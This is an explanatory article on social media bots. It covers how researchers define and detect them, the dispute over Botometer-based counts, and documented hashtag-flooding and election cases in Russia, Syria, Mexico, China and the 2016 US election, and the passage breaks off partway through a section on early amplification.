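# Social bots in political discussion, public health, civil unrest and financial markets: the documented cases

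## What a social bot is and how researchers identify one

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. The software may post, repost, like, follow or reply, either on a timetable or in response to other accounts. Social bots first became common on Twitter (renamed X in 2023) because the company let outside programmers connect scripts through an open interface (an API). Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, describe one of the earliest political uses, a smear campaign that a small network of automated accounts ran against a candidate in the 2010 Massachusetts special election. Researchers have since reported social bots in national elections, vaccine debates and protests, and in the promotion of shares and cryptocurrencies.

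Most of these reports include a number, such as the percentage of accounts in a debate that were bots. That number depends heavily on how the researchers defined and identified bots, and specialists still disagree sharply about both.

### Bots, trolls and accounts in between

Some researchers reserve the word "bot" for accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, define it more broadly, as any fully or partly automated account. They leave out intent and resemblance to a human because these, unlike automation, are matters of judgement.

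The broad definition includes many useful accounts. In *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots*, Ng and Carley (2025) sort bots into fifteen types, such as accounts that send earthquake and weather warnings and accounts that answer false claims with references to fact-checking sites. They point out that detection programs do not separate helpful bots from harmful ones, so a count of bots does not show how many are manipulative. An account's purpose can also change. Ng and Carley mention bots that posted about food before calling for violence during the 2021 conflict between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

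Trolls are not social bots. A troll is a person, often paid, who posts under a false identity. The best-known trolls worked for the Internet Research Agency, a company outside St Petersburg with links to the Russian government. Journalists used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, and Gorwa and Guilbeault note that some Polish speakers use the two words for the same thing. The difference matters for evidence because a program that looks for signs of automation is unlikely to flag an account that a person runs by hand.

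The words "bot" and "botnet" have different meanings in computer security, where a bot is a machine infected with malware and a botnet is a network of such machines that sends spam or overwhelms websites with traffic. On social media, a botnet is a group of bots that one operator created or runs for a common purpose, and it need not involve hacking. An account that an intruder has hijacked becomes a social bot only if the intruder then runs it with software.

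The hardest accounts to classify are the partly automated ones, which researchers call cyborgs. Gorwa and Guilbeault find that no one has settled how much automation makes an account a cyborg. They ask whether the term covers a person who schedules a week of posts in advance, or a broadcaster whose headlines go out automatically while an editor occasionally checks in. They also describe volunteers who let their real profiles be automated for a political cause during the 2017 British general election. All of these accounts are bots under the broad definition, but hardly any are under the narrow one.

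### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers outside the platforms work mostly from public data on what an account posted, when, and who reposted it. From this they can statistically label hundreds of thousands of accounts at a time by how closely each resembles known bots. The labels can show what the suspected bots promoted and whom they addressed, but they give almost no evidence of who operated the accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault stress that academics cannot see the IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints that would tie accounts to a common owner. If a study finds that bots favoured a candidate, the operator could still be the campaign, a foreign government, a marketing firm or an enthusiast running a script.

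Platforms do hold that private data, so when a company removes a network and says that one organisation ran it, the claim has a better foundation, but outsiders can seldom check it. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, observe that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have an incentive to misrepresent how common bots are. Twitter put bots at under 5% of its monetisable users; Musk, while negotiating to buy the company, said the share was much higher, and nobody without internal data could settle the matter. Even with the data, attribution can fail, since a careful operator can disguise an IP address. Takedowns also don't show how many bots there are, because platforms often remove accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means working together while hiding who runs them,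 and both trolls and bots can do that.

Court filings, leaked documents and forensic investigations provide the most direct evidence about a bot's operator. They can contain names, payments, instructions to staff or the control software itself. A forensic case can be quite small. Josh Russell, for example, identified a set of accounts as automated and run by one person to amplify right-wing influence in the United States, and these accounts later served as training data for detectors. Such records exist for only a few operations and rarely contain reliable information about the audience. They may also overstate results, since operators have reason to exaggerate to clients, and a prosecutor's charge remains an allegation until a court has tested it.

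### How a detector turns behaviour into a bot count

Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University launched under the name BotOrNot, supplied the bot labels in many of the best-known studies. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped make it, explain in *Social Bots* how it works. The makers first gathered accounts already labelled "human" or "bot", using human annotators, verified celebrity accounts, fake followers bought from vendors, and bots that declared themselves. For each account, the program computed more than a thousand features of its profile, friends and network, and of the timing, wording and sentiment of its posts. The makers then trained a random forest to tell the two groups apart. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which sorts accounts using a series of yes/no questions about the features.

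Early versions of Botometer scored an account by the fraction of decision trees in the model that classified it as a bot. A score of 0.6 meant that 60% of the trees had done so, but many users misread it as a 60% chance that the account was a bot. From its third version, Botometer returned recalibrated scores and added a "complete automation probability", which applies Bayes' theorem and assumes that 15% of all accounts are bots. The probability depends heavily on that assumption. If a certain score is four times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has a 41% chance of being a bot when 15% of accounts are bots, but only a 17% chance when 5% are.

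To report what percentage of accounts were bots, a researcher must choose a threshold score and count every account above it as a bot. These thresholds have varied widely. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, list studies that used 0.43 and 0.76 on the same scale from 0 to 1. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered the customary threshold of 0.5 to 0.3 because the third version of Botometer had shifted the scale, and *Botometer 101* (2022) warns that results from different versions are usually not comparable. Some studies use more than one threshold. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) treats accounts above 0.65 as bots, accounts below 0.5 as human and everything between as unknown. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by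 Bots* (2026) repeats its analysis at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, in steps of 0.1. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar check when a study needs a yes/no label, but they prefer to compare the whole distribution of scores between two groups.

Botometer cannot score every account. In *Deterrence Effects*, it could rate 66.9% of the 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation. Most of the others had disappeared or been suspended by Twitter, and suspended accounts may well include more bots than those that remained.

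Other methods compare accounts with each other rather than with known bots. The researcher measures how similar the accounts are, for instance in what they repost and at which second, and clusters those that match too closely. This requires no labelled examples, so it can find a new type of botnet, even one whose members look ordinary individually. But it detects coordination, which also occurs among people and openly run accounts. Ng and Carley describe regional accounts of the Australian broadcaster 7News that repost the parent account in unison. Group methods are also specialised. Cresci and colleagues give the example of a detector for synchronised reposting, which would not work against bots that only follow other accounts.

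### Why a good detector can still give a bad count

A false positive is a human account that a detector classifies as a bot. When bots are rare, false positives can outnumber the bots a detector finds, even if it seldom errs. For example, if 5% of 100,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and flags 5% of humans would flag 4,500 bots and 4,750 humans.

| | Bots | Humans | Total |
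|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 4,750 | 9,250 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 90,250 | 90,750 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 9,250 of the 100,000 accounts, but 4,750 of those flagged are people. A study using this result will overestimate the share of bots at 9.25%, nearly double the true share, and its findings about what "the bots" posted will describe a group that is just over half human.

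If p is the true share of bots, the measured share is 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p). Even with no bots, the detector would report 5%. A researcher can solve the formula for p, but only with the right error rates. If the detector flagged 7% of humans in this debate, the same measured share of 9.25% would correspond to a true share of about 2.7%. The error rates come from tests on accounts already known to be bots or humans, and they may not hold for the followers of a German party or for people arguing about vaccines.

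### The dispute over bot research

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer's error rates on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts belonged mostly to members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots openly identified themselves as bots. They also included a labelled set that Botometer's developers had used. They collected scores every day for three months in 2019, then reweighted the data so that bots made up 15%. At a strict threshold of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human and the tool missed about 80% of the bots, so a study would have reported a bot share of roughly 5% instead of 15%.

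Scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2% of the openly declared bots were above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked by hand 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged, they found a trace of automation in one, who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter. Most of the others had not been tweeting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that Botometer's fourth version, released after their tests, performed better. They did not call for researchers to abandon the tool, but advised them to check a substantial sample of accounts by hand in every new study.

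Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, rejected such studies altogether. They argued that counting bots with a threshold is circular because the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the study sets out to measure. A researcher who expects many bots will pick a low threshold and find many. Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, at the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter. A year later it flagged 0.4%, and they suspect that its developers had added those accounts to the training data in the meantime.

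Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study by Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger, who had found that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 federal election campaign. Using the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged followers, picked at regular intervals down the list, and judged none to be a bot. Over a fifth had only ever posted one tweet. They also inspected 121 flagged accounts from a study of vaccine tweets by Adam Dunn and colleagues. Of these, 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation, and the other five were automated but harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the field was "fundamentally flawed" and that they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot.

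Their hand checks are strong evidence against the counts they examined, but weaker evidence that there were no bots. When a sample of 109 accounts contains no bots, the true share could still be as high as about 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged followers. Both samples also came from a single tool.

Hays and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. In one of the most widely used collections of labelled accounts, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was enough to separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts in that collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted the word. In another collection, checking whether Twitter had verified the account worked well because the compilers had automatically labelled verified accounts human. A detector trained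 on such data learns to recognise how the accounts were collected and labelled. When Hays and colleagues trained a classifier on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on bots and on humans) was between 0.52 and 0.57 for six of ten collections, where guessing gives 0.5. They ran this test with their own classifiers and only a few profile features, so it bears on Botometer only indirectly. But Yang and colleagues, who develop Botometer, had also found that classifiers trained on one collection often did poorly on another, and they redesigned its fourth version around separate classifiers for different kinds of bot.

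Cresci, Yang, Filippo Menczer and three others wrote the reply. They had a stake in the dispute, since Menczer and Yang helped to build Botometer and Cresci had compiled several of the collections that Hays and colleagues criticised. Their best point against Gallwitz and Kreil is that the repeat of the German study used a different version of Botometer and a different set of followers, so it cannot show what was on Keller and Klinger's original list. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil counted as human some accounts that cross-posted through apps, which are bots under the broad definition. They add that politicians are poor stand-ins for ordinary users because their staff often post through dedicated software.

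Other objections are weaker. Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged German accounts, but a sample's precision depends far more on its size than on the fraction it covers. They also object to the handling of accounts that no longer existed. Gallwitz and Kreil set aside 11 such accounts in the vaccine sample before scaling their result up to the full list, but even if all 11 had been bots, 88% of the sample would still have been human.

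Cresci and colleagues rightly object that Hays and colleagues drew conclusions about the whole field after testing only detectors that learn from labelled single accounts, leaving out methods that look for groups. They also argue that no one could assemble a complete and unbiased collection of bots, because each botnet has its own peculiarities and undiscovered botnets are necessarily missing. This excuses the people who compile the collections, but Cresci and colleagues thereby concede that a detector will do worst on bots that nobody has yet found.

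The two sides agree about practice more than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is nowhere near solved, that no detector finds every type of bot, and that researchers should check some of the labels by hand. Unlike the critics, they think some of the findings hold up, and they can point to cases in which platforms independently removed accounts that researchers had already identified. A percentage based only on a threshold, with no hand check and no list of accounts for others to inspect, is weak evidence of how many bots took part in a debate. A cluster of accounts that acted in close coordination, and that a platform later removed on its own evidence, is much better evidence that somebody ran a botnet.

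### Measures of reach

Even a correct count of bots does not show how much they mattered. Their share of accounts can differ greatly from their share of posts. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, cites a study by Chengcheng Shao and colleagues of links to unreliable news sites in 2016 and 2017. Bots were 6% of the sampled accounts that shared such links but produced 31% of the tweets containing them. These figures do not show whether anyone read the tweets.

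Exposure is the number of times real users could have seen, or did see, a bot's posts. Potential exposure is easy to calculate by adding up followers, but the total is usually far too high because followers miss most posts and may themselves be bots. Dunn and colleagues instead took a panel of 53,188 American Twitter users and measured how much of the vaccine material those users were exposed to came from bots, which excludes bot posts that reached nobody. Platforms' own view counts also need care, since Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that automated accounts can inflate them and that outsiders cannot correct for this.

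Centrality measures how important an account is in the network of reposts, replies and mentions. An account has high centrality if many others repost it or, in more elaborate versions of the measure, if well-connected accounts do. Bots can raise each other's centrality by reposting one another, so the measure is most informative when researchers count only reposts by humans.

Most people who worry about bots worry that they change opinions, which is the hardest effect to measure. Researchers need to know what people thought before and after they encountered the bots, and what similar people who never encountered them thought. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* is one of the few attempts, and it measures the mood of real activists and their willingness to keep taking part. Cresci and colleagues write that measuring bots' effects remains largely unexplored and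 that there is no scientific consensus on how effectively bots influence people.

### The loss of Twitter data

Nearly all of this research depended on Twitter, which gave academics free access to its public data on a scale that Facebook never matched. This is why most documented social bots are Twitter bots. Twitter ended free access in 2023, under Musk, and Yang and colleagues report that many projects stopped or were suspended as a result. Reddit also restricted its free data, and Meta announced the end of CrowdTangle, the main tool for studying Facebook and Instagram from outside. Bot operators lost much less, since they can run accounts from banks of cheap phones without using the API. They have also gained large language models, AI systems that can write new posts for every account, which deprives detectors of repeated text as a clue.

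The European Union's Digital Services Act now obliges large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request. TikTok, Meta and Google have opened data access programmes, but Cresci and colleagues describe these as much narrower than the access researchers had before, with opaque and demanding applications. Outside researchers can still reanalyse old Twitter collections or study open networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky. To study recent activity on the largest platforms, they rely far more than before on what companies, courts and governments publish.

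The current version of Botometer, Botometer X, no longer fetches and scores an account's recent posts on request. It runs in "archival mode" and returns scores that the team calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Accounts opened after that date have no archived score. The scores come from BotometerLite, a faster but somewhat less accurate model that uses only profile information. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to *Botometer Pro Api*, Indiana University's catalogue entry for the service.

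## Protest hashtags flooded in Russia in 2011 and Syria in 2012

Hashtags let people find posts on a topic, and protesters use them to learn where a crowd is gathering and where the police are waiting. Anyone can post to a hashtag, so someone who controls enough accounts can fill it with irrelevant or hostile posts until the genuine ones are hard to find, which is called hashtag flooding. Other bots join the debate. *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018) describes bots that addressed people discussing the Catalan referendum of 2017, and *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* describes bots that addressed people discussing the Extinction Rebellion protests of 2019. A later network urged people to revolt in Iran.

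### The Russian flood of December 2011

Russia held a parliamentary election in December 2011, and protests against the disputed result began in Moscow's Triumphal Square. On 5 and 6 December, thousands of automated accounts flooded the hashtags Russians were using to discuss the election. Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, reconstructed the flood from Twitter's registration and login records.

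The researchers started from the hashtag for Triumphal Square and added other popular hashtags posted by the accounts that used it, for a total of twenty. Of the 46,846 accounts that posted to these hashtags over the two days, they identified 25,860 as bots. The bots sent 440,793 tweets, at a peak of 1,846 a minute, while real users sent 876,774. Bots made up 55% of the accounts but sent only a third of the tweets, an average of about 17 each compared with 42 for real users. Because the operator spread the tweets across so many accounts, a search for unusually active accounts would probably have missed many of the bots.

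Many of the bots' posts were incomprehensible, and some were partisan jeers. *How to Stop a Twitter Revolution*, an ABC News report (Ferran, 2011), describes a young Muscovite who searches for the square's hashtag and gets hundreds of unrelated or angry pro-government messages, including one that calls an opposition leader a "headless freak".

Twitter's spam filter had already suspended 24,203 of the accounts. The suspensions alone are imperfect evidence that these were bots, because the filter penalises posting to many hashtags, which a keen protester might also do. Registration records provided independent evidence. Almost all the bots (99.5%) had signed up with an address from the Russian email provider mail.ru, and their names and addresses followed four patterns that real mail.ru users did not share. Thomas and colleagues used these patterns to find 1,657 bots that the filter had missed.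 They checked 150 of these by hand and judged 2% to be false positives.

The same patterns matched about 975,000 Twitter accounts registered over the previous year, only about 3% of which took part in the flood. Four in five of these accounts had no friends, no followers and no tweets. Thomas and colleagues concluded that a dealer had created the accounts in bulk and that whoever ran the flood had bought some of them. The buyer then linked the purchased accounts together. A typical bot followed 121 accounts, three-quarters of them other bots, and accounts registered months apart belonged to the same network, which suggests a single operator. The operator's interest in politics also predated the election. In May 2011, 4,215 of the accounts posted for the first time, deriding a prominent anti-corruption blogger, but they had no real followers, so hardly anyone can have seen the tweets.

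Login locations separated the bots from real users just as clearly. In these discussions, 56% of real users' logins came from Russia, compared with 1% of the bots'. The bots' logins came from all over the world, with the largest share, 14%, from Japan. A blacklist of machines that send spam or spread malware contained 39% of the bots' IP addresses and 21% of the real users'. The blacklist is therefore imprecise, but the gap suggests that the operator was using at least some hijacked computers. Someone in Moscow could have used hijacked machines in Japan, so the 1% figure is weak evidence of where the operator was. Thomas and colleagues do not identify the operator.

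Twitter then had two kinds of search. Real-time search put the newest posts first, so whoever posted most filled the page. The default, relevance search, favoured popular posts and accounts close to the searcher's connections and interests. Thomas and colleagues found that, for the flooded hashtags, relevance search returned 53% fewer bot tweets than real-time search, and 64% fewer among the five most recent results, which appeared at the top. Users ran about 1.1 million relevance searches and 233,000 real-time ones, so more than four in five searches had this partial protection. These figures cover every post returned, whether or not the searcher scrolled down to it, and the paper does not report what share of the results bots still filled.

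### The Syrian botnet of 2012

Verkamp and Gupta, in *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013), compared the Russian case with similar floods of protest hashtags in those years, one in Syria, one in Mexico and two related to China. The spam varied too much for them to generalise about its content, but in all five incidents the accounts had been registered in blocks and had automatically generated usernames.

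The best-studied Syrian network was much smaller than the Russian one and lasted much longer. Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016), in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, came across it while studying how people reposted one another around events in the civil war. From April 2012 they collected tweets in Arabic or English that mentioned Syria or five of its cities, and the same clusters of accounts kept turning up. Of 20 of the busiest accounts, 17 had stopped posting at the same moment, at about 6:30 a.m. UTC on 20 November 2012, because Twitter had suspended them. The last posts of all 17 were reposts of a single account, an automated news feed. The researchers traced reposts backwards from there and found a network of 130 accounts.

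Fifteen of the 130 accounts may not have been bots. They typically posted 11 times a week, seldom reposted the others and kept posting through a week when the rest of the network fell silent. Abokhodair and colleagues suspected that they were real people who had unknowingly reposted a bot. Tracing reposts can also misidentify people as bots.

The network grew slowly, from two active core bots in week 1 to 64 in week 28. During the first 11 weeks, 43 accounts appeared and vanished, typically after two weeks, and the researchers suspect that the operators were testing prototypes. In week 14 the news feed began posting and the network settled into a routine. The feed wrote more than 2,000 original posts a week, and the other core bots reposted almost nothing but the feed and each other. A typical core bot posted about every six minutes, day and night, and about every two minutes in week 28,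 the network's busiest week. Twitter suspended the network in week 33.

The researchers sorted about 1,000 of the botnet's original posts, and similar samples from ordinary users, into categories based on their content.

| Content | Botnet | Other Arabic posts | Other English posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about the war | 52.6% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Opinion | 12.4% | 45.3% | 25.8% |
| Other matter, not clearly about the war | 31.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
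| Spam or phishing | 1.3% | 1.0% | 24.9% |
| Everything else | 1.9% | 15.9% | 7.8% |

Nearly a third of the botnet's posts carried the Syria hashtag but had no clear connection to the war. Some were dull domestic news, such as a youth employment scheme or a plan to produce 25 short films. Others covered events abroad, such as Hurricane Sandy and the sexual abuse scandal at the BBC. Abokhodair and colleagues call the domestic posts a smoke screen, because they hide news of the war, and the foreign ones misdirection, because they draw readers to other dramas. They distinguish both from astroturfing, in which bots repeat an opinion to make it look popular. Bots meant to fake public support would have needed to express opinions and pass as people, but the Syrian bots expressed few opinions and made little effort to seem human.

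This reading is plausible but not secure. More than half the posts were war news, much of it from three websites linked to Syria's state news agency. These posts often called the opposition terrorists, which is ordinary propaganda. A script that copied everything from pro-government sites would also have produced bulletins about film funding and hurricanes, even if nobody had planned a distraction. The "other" category, which matters most here, was also one of the hardest to apply. Two coders who sorted the same 120 English posts agreed only moderately on it (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and one person coded all the Arabic posts. Still, the gap between 31.8% and 2.8% is far too wide to be a coding error.

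Few real users reposted the botnet's posts. Over the whole period, 181 of its posts reached the weekly list of the 100 most reposted, but only 15 of those were reposted by anyone outside the botnet. One reached fourth place with 1,041 reposts, so the botnet's accounts must have reposted it eight times each on average. The post that real users shared most, with 237 reposts, linked to a political cartoon, which suggests that people were more willing to share opinion than posts meant to distract. But reposts are a poor measure of distraction, which works if people search for Syria and find posts about a hurricane, and nobody measured how often that happened.

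### Filling a channel and diverting attention within it

The Russian operator made the hashtag useless by flooding it with posts, which did not need to make sense or interest anyone. Thomas and colleagues call this message dilution. It takes many accounts and is conspicuous, but it only has to last as long as people urgently need the hashtag, which in this case was two days. The Syrian botnet left the hashtag readable but changed its content. People who searched for Syria found real headlines in good Arabic, but fewer of them were about the war. This took about a hundred accounts posting for months, and the network lasted most of a year before Twitter closed it.

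The two methods also need different defences. Ranking posts by popularity pushes gibberish down, as it did in Russia. But the Syrian bots reposted their own posts to make them look popular, so a ranking based on reposts alone could have helped them. Twitter's relevance search also used the searcher's own connections, which are harder for a botnet to fake.

### Mexico's "Peñabots"

Mexican activists reported hashtag flooding under President Enrique Peña Nieto and named the accounts Peñabots after him. The best-known case followed the disappearance of 43 trainee teachers in September 2014. In November, a senior prosecutor ended a press conference about the investigation with the words "ya me cansé" (I'm tired), and #YaMeCanse became the most active protest hashtag on Mexican Twitter up to that time. *On the influence of social bots in online protests* (Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues,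 2016) reports that users complained of accounts flooding the hashtag by posting it over and over. Users moved to #YaMeCanse2, the suspected spammers followed, and the pattern repeated up to #YaMeCanse25.

The number of bots is much less certain. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues ran 28,159 accounts through BotOrNot, an early version of Botometer. Its model was trained on English, so they relied on features that do not depend on language. Based on the timing of their posts, 4% to 5% of the accounts scored above 0.65, but false positives alone could explain that share. Twitter had deleted a further 10% to 14% of the accounts, and the researchers think many of those were bots. Their data came from an activist who had recorded each hashtag only for short periods, and they call the results preliminary. The move from hashtag to hashtag is better evidence than the scores that users faced a real nuisance.

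The evidence linking the accounts to the government is weaker still. Erin Gallagher, who tracked them, told Vice's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent* (2015) that they had begun by promoting Peña Nieto in the 2012 election. She also said that during a protest in December 2014, a user posted a map under #RompeElMiedo ("break the fear") to steer marchers away from the police, and bots then spammed the hashtag. Her abstract for a talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, also mentions smear campaigns and death threats. But according to Motherboard's *The Protest Mexico's Pro-Government Twitter Bots Couldn't Silence*, she conceded that it was hard to link the bots directly to the administration. The accounts' behaviour served the government, but no one has published payments, instructions or login data showing that it ran them.

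### A flood without a censor? China in November 2022

In November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed the government's COVID controls for obstructing the victims' escape, and protests spread to several cities. China blocks Twitter, but people reached it through virtual private networks. When they searched in Chinese for Beijing or Shanghai, they found advertisements for escorts and gambling sites where they expected news of the protests.

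Spam on Twitter during the 2022 protests in China looked like a repeat of the flooding in Russia. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on the abuse of social media, wrote that it first looked like an intentional attack, according to Semafor's *Twitter's Chinese "sex bots" may just be sex bots* (2022). By the end of that week he allowed that Twitter's spam controls outside English might be collapsing. NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022) counted more than 3,500 accounts that named China's largest cities and tweeted over 72 times a day. The number of these accounts peaked on 28 November, during the protests.

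Stamos's colleague David Thiel argued in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* (2022) that much of the surge was an illusion. Platforms take days to detect spam and then delete it in batches, so a search of past posts shows a lot of spam from the last few days and little from before, even if spammers post the same amount every day.

Thiel tested this by repeatedly searching for the Chinese names of 39 cities. His first search, on 29 November, showed a steep rise in tweets on the 27th and 28th, nearly all of it spam. When he searched for the same days again on 8 December, the peak of about 70,000 tweets on the 28th had shrunk by almost half. A search on 4 December, after the protests had largely ended, showed a new surge over the previous two days, higher than those in November. A search covering two weeks found plenty of the same spam from 15 November, nine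 days before the fire, and a lull from the 21st to the 26th. The rise that remained on the 27th matched the rise in reposts, which were mostly genuine.

Thiel also thought that a government trying to hide the protests would have flooded protest slogans such as "white paper revolution", not the names of whole cities. Commercial spammers constantly replace the accounts they lose, so they normally use new and long-dormant accounts, which some observers had taken as signs of a state operation. The spam drowned out news of the protests, but Thiel found no evidence that anyone had intended it to.

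The repeated searches are strong evidence against a surge but weaker evidence about motive, since a government could hire spammers who were already at work. Other reporting also suggests that the motive was advertising. The journalist Vicky Xu worked on a New York Times analysis that found the spam under Chinese names for cities with protests, cities without them and cities abroad. She spoke to people behind two of the escort services, who said that they were advertising. One seller quoted about $1,400 a month for 200 bots. DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, also judged the advertising genuine and the suppression a coincidence in *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community on X* (2024). It found similar spam in May 2024 burying Chinese-language search results for "Australia" on the day a spy story broke there.

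Thiel's objection does not undermine the older cases. Thomas and colleagues had Twitter's records of suspended accounts, and Abokhodair and colleagues collected tweets while the botnet was still running. Unlike the Chinese spam, the Russian bots also flooded the protest's own hashtags, jeered at one side and had attacked an opposition figure months earlier.

In *Connective action and digital repression during China's COVID-19 protests*, Kulichkina, Balluff and colleagues (2026) identified 13,557 accounts that repeatedly reposted the same tweets within two minutes of each other. Most of the reposts supported the protests, but about 15% contained offensive material, mainly pornography, or irrelevant material. The 759 accounts behind the offensive material revived old posts at the height of the protests, whereas advertisers usually push new ones, and only 75 of the accounts kept up the coordinated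 reposting afterwards. Kulichkina and colleagues find it hard to explain this by profit alone or to attribute it to government supporters. These accounts are probably not the ones Thiel studied, because he found that the city spammers did not repost. Most of the flood in city searches was therefore probably advertising, but a smaller group of reposting accounts remains unexplained.

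## The 2016 US presidential election

Political bots appeared in American elections years before 2016. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, point to two cases from 2010. One was the smear campaign in the special election for a Massachusetts Senate seat. In the other, during that year's midterms, bots supported some candidates and attacked others with thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites.

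### The estimate of 400,000 bots

Bessi and Ferrara collected election tweets between 16 September and 21 October 2016, a period that included all three presidential debates. They chose 23 hashtags and keywords, with roughly equal numbers for the two main candidates, and queried Twitter's search interface every ten seconds, apart from two breaks for maintenance. This gave them 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts.

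Twitter limited how many accounts Bessi and Ferrara could look up, so they used BotOrNot to score only the 50,000 most active. These were about 2% of the accounts but had posted 12.6 million of the tweets. Bessi and Ferrara classified the 7,183 accounts that scored above 0.5 as bots and 40,163 as human. The rest were too close to the threshold or no longer existed. They then applied these proportions to the whole collection and estimated that it contained 400,000 bots, about 15% of all accounts, which had posted 3.8 million tweets, about 19% of the total.

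The extrapolation to 400,000 bots is the weakest step. The 50,000 accounts scored had posted about 250 election tweets each, and the other 2.7 million about three each. BotOrNot treats incessant posting as a sign of automation, so it should flag a larger share of the busiest accounts than of those that tweeted about the election three times in a month. More than 98% of the supposed 400,000 bots were never scored. The better-supported figure is that the accounts BotOrNot flagged posted 2.3 million tweets, or 11% of the collection.

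The accounts counted as bots also include an unknown number of people. If BotOrNot caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of humans, a measured share of 15% would mean a true share of about 12%. If it flagged 10% of humans, the true share would be about 6%. Bessi and Ferrara checked a few hundred of the highest-scoring accounts by hand, but only to rule out recognisable organisations such as news agencies. They did not report checking for ordinary people, and the tool misclassified many real people in Gallwitz and Kreil's later tests.

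Bessi and Ferrara also compared the two candidates' supporters, counting only accounts whose favourite hashtags clearly backed one side. BotOrNot flagged 1,867 of 17,202 Trump supporters (11%) and 590 of 7,112 Clinton supporters (8%). Trump had about three times as many suspected bots as Clinton, but he had more than twice as many human supporters in the data, which accounts for most of the gap. The tweets from his suspected bots were also unusually positive, with almost none negative about him, which Bessi and Ferrara thought could give a false impression of grassroots enthusiasm.

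People seldom replied to the suspected bots, but they reposted them about as often as they reposted other people. Bessi and Ferrara concluded that bots were very effective at spreading information. However, the repost rates would also be similar if many of the suspected bots were actually people.

### Links to unreliable news sites

In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues studied who was posting links to unreliable news. They took 120 websites, some on the left and some on the right, that journalists and fact-checkers had listed as routinely publishing false or misleading stories. From mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017, they collected every public tweet that linked to an article on these sites, a total of 13.6 million tweets and 389,569 articles. For comparison, they collected 1.1 million tweets that linked to seven fact-checking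 organisations.

The researchers judged sites rather than individual articles because checking all 390,000 articles was not feasible. To test this approach, two reviewers read samples of the articles and could verify fewer than 15%. The list of sites included satirical ones such as *The Onion* because readers sometimes mistake satire for news, but the results for the most viral stories held without *The Onion*.

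To find out how many of the accounts were bots, Shao and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from those that had shared at least one such link. Botometer could score 915 of them. According to the supplement to their 2017 preprint, 54 accounts (6%) scored above 0.5, and these had posted 3,587 of the sample's 11,656 tweets with links to the sites (31%). The researchers also scored 961 of the accounts that had posted the most links and labelled 33% of them as bots.

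The widely quoted 6% and 31% therefore come from 54 accounts. In a sample of 915, a detector that flagged 5% of humans would flag about 46 accounts even if the sample contained no bots, so the 6% is weak evidence of how common bots were. The 31% share of tweets is harder to dismiss. The 54 accounts posted an average of 66 links each, compared with about nine for the others. Shao and colleagues found no correlation between an account's bot score and its overall activity, which suggests that Botometer was not just flagging very active people. Some accounts also posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times, which hardly anyone does by hand. A small number of extremely active accounts posted a large part of the links, and at least some of them were automated.

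Shao and colleagues then looked for ways in which bots might help an article to spread.

**Early amplification.** Shao and colleagues took the 1,000 most viral stories from the sites and a sample of 60,000 accounts that had shared them. They aligned the stories by when each first appeared on Twitter and examined the first hour of sharing. Accounts with high bot scores were most common in the first few seconds. The researchers conjecture that many users see an article because of this early burst, which makes it more likely to go viral.

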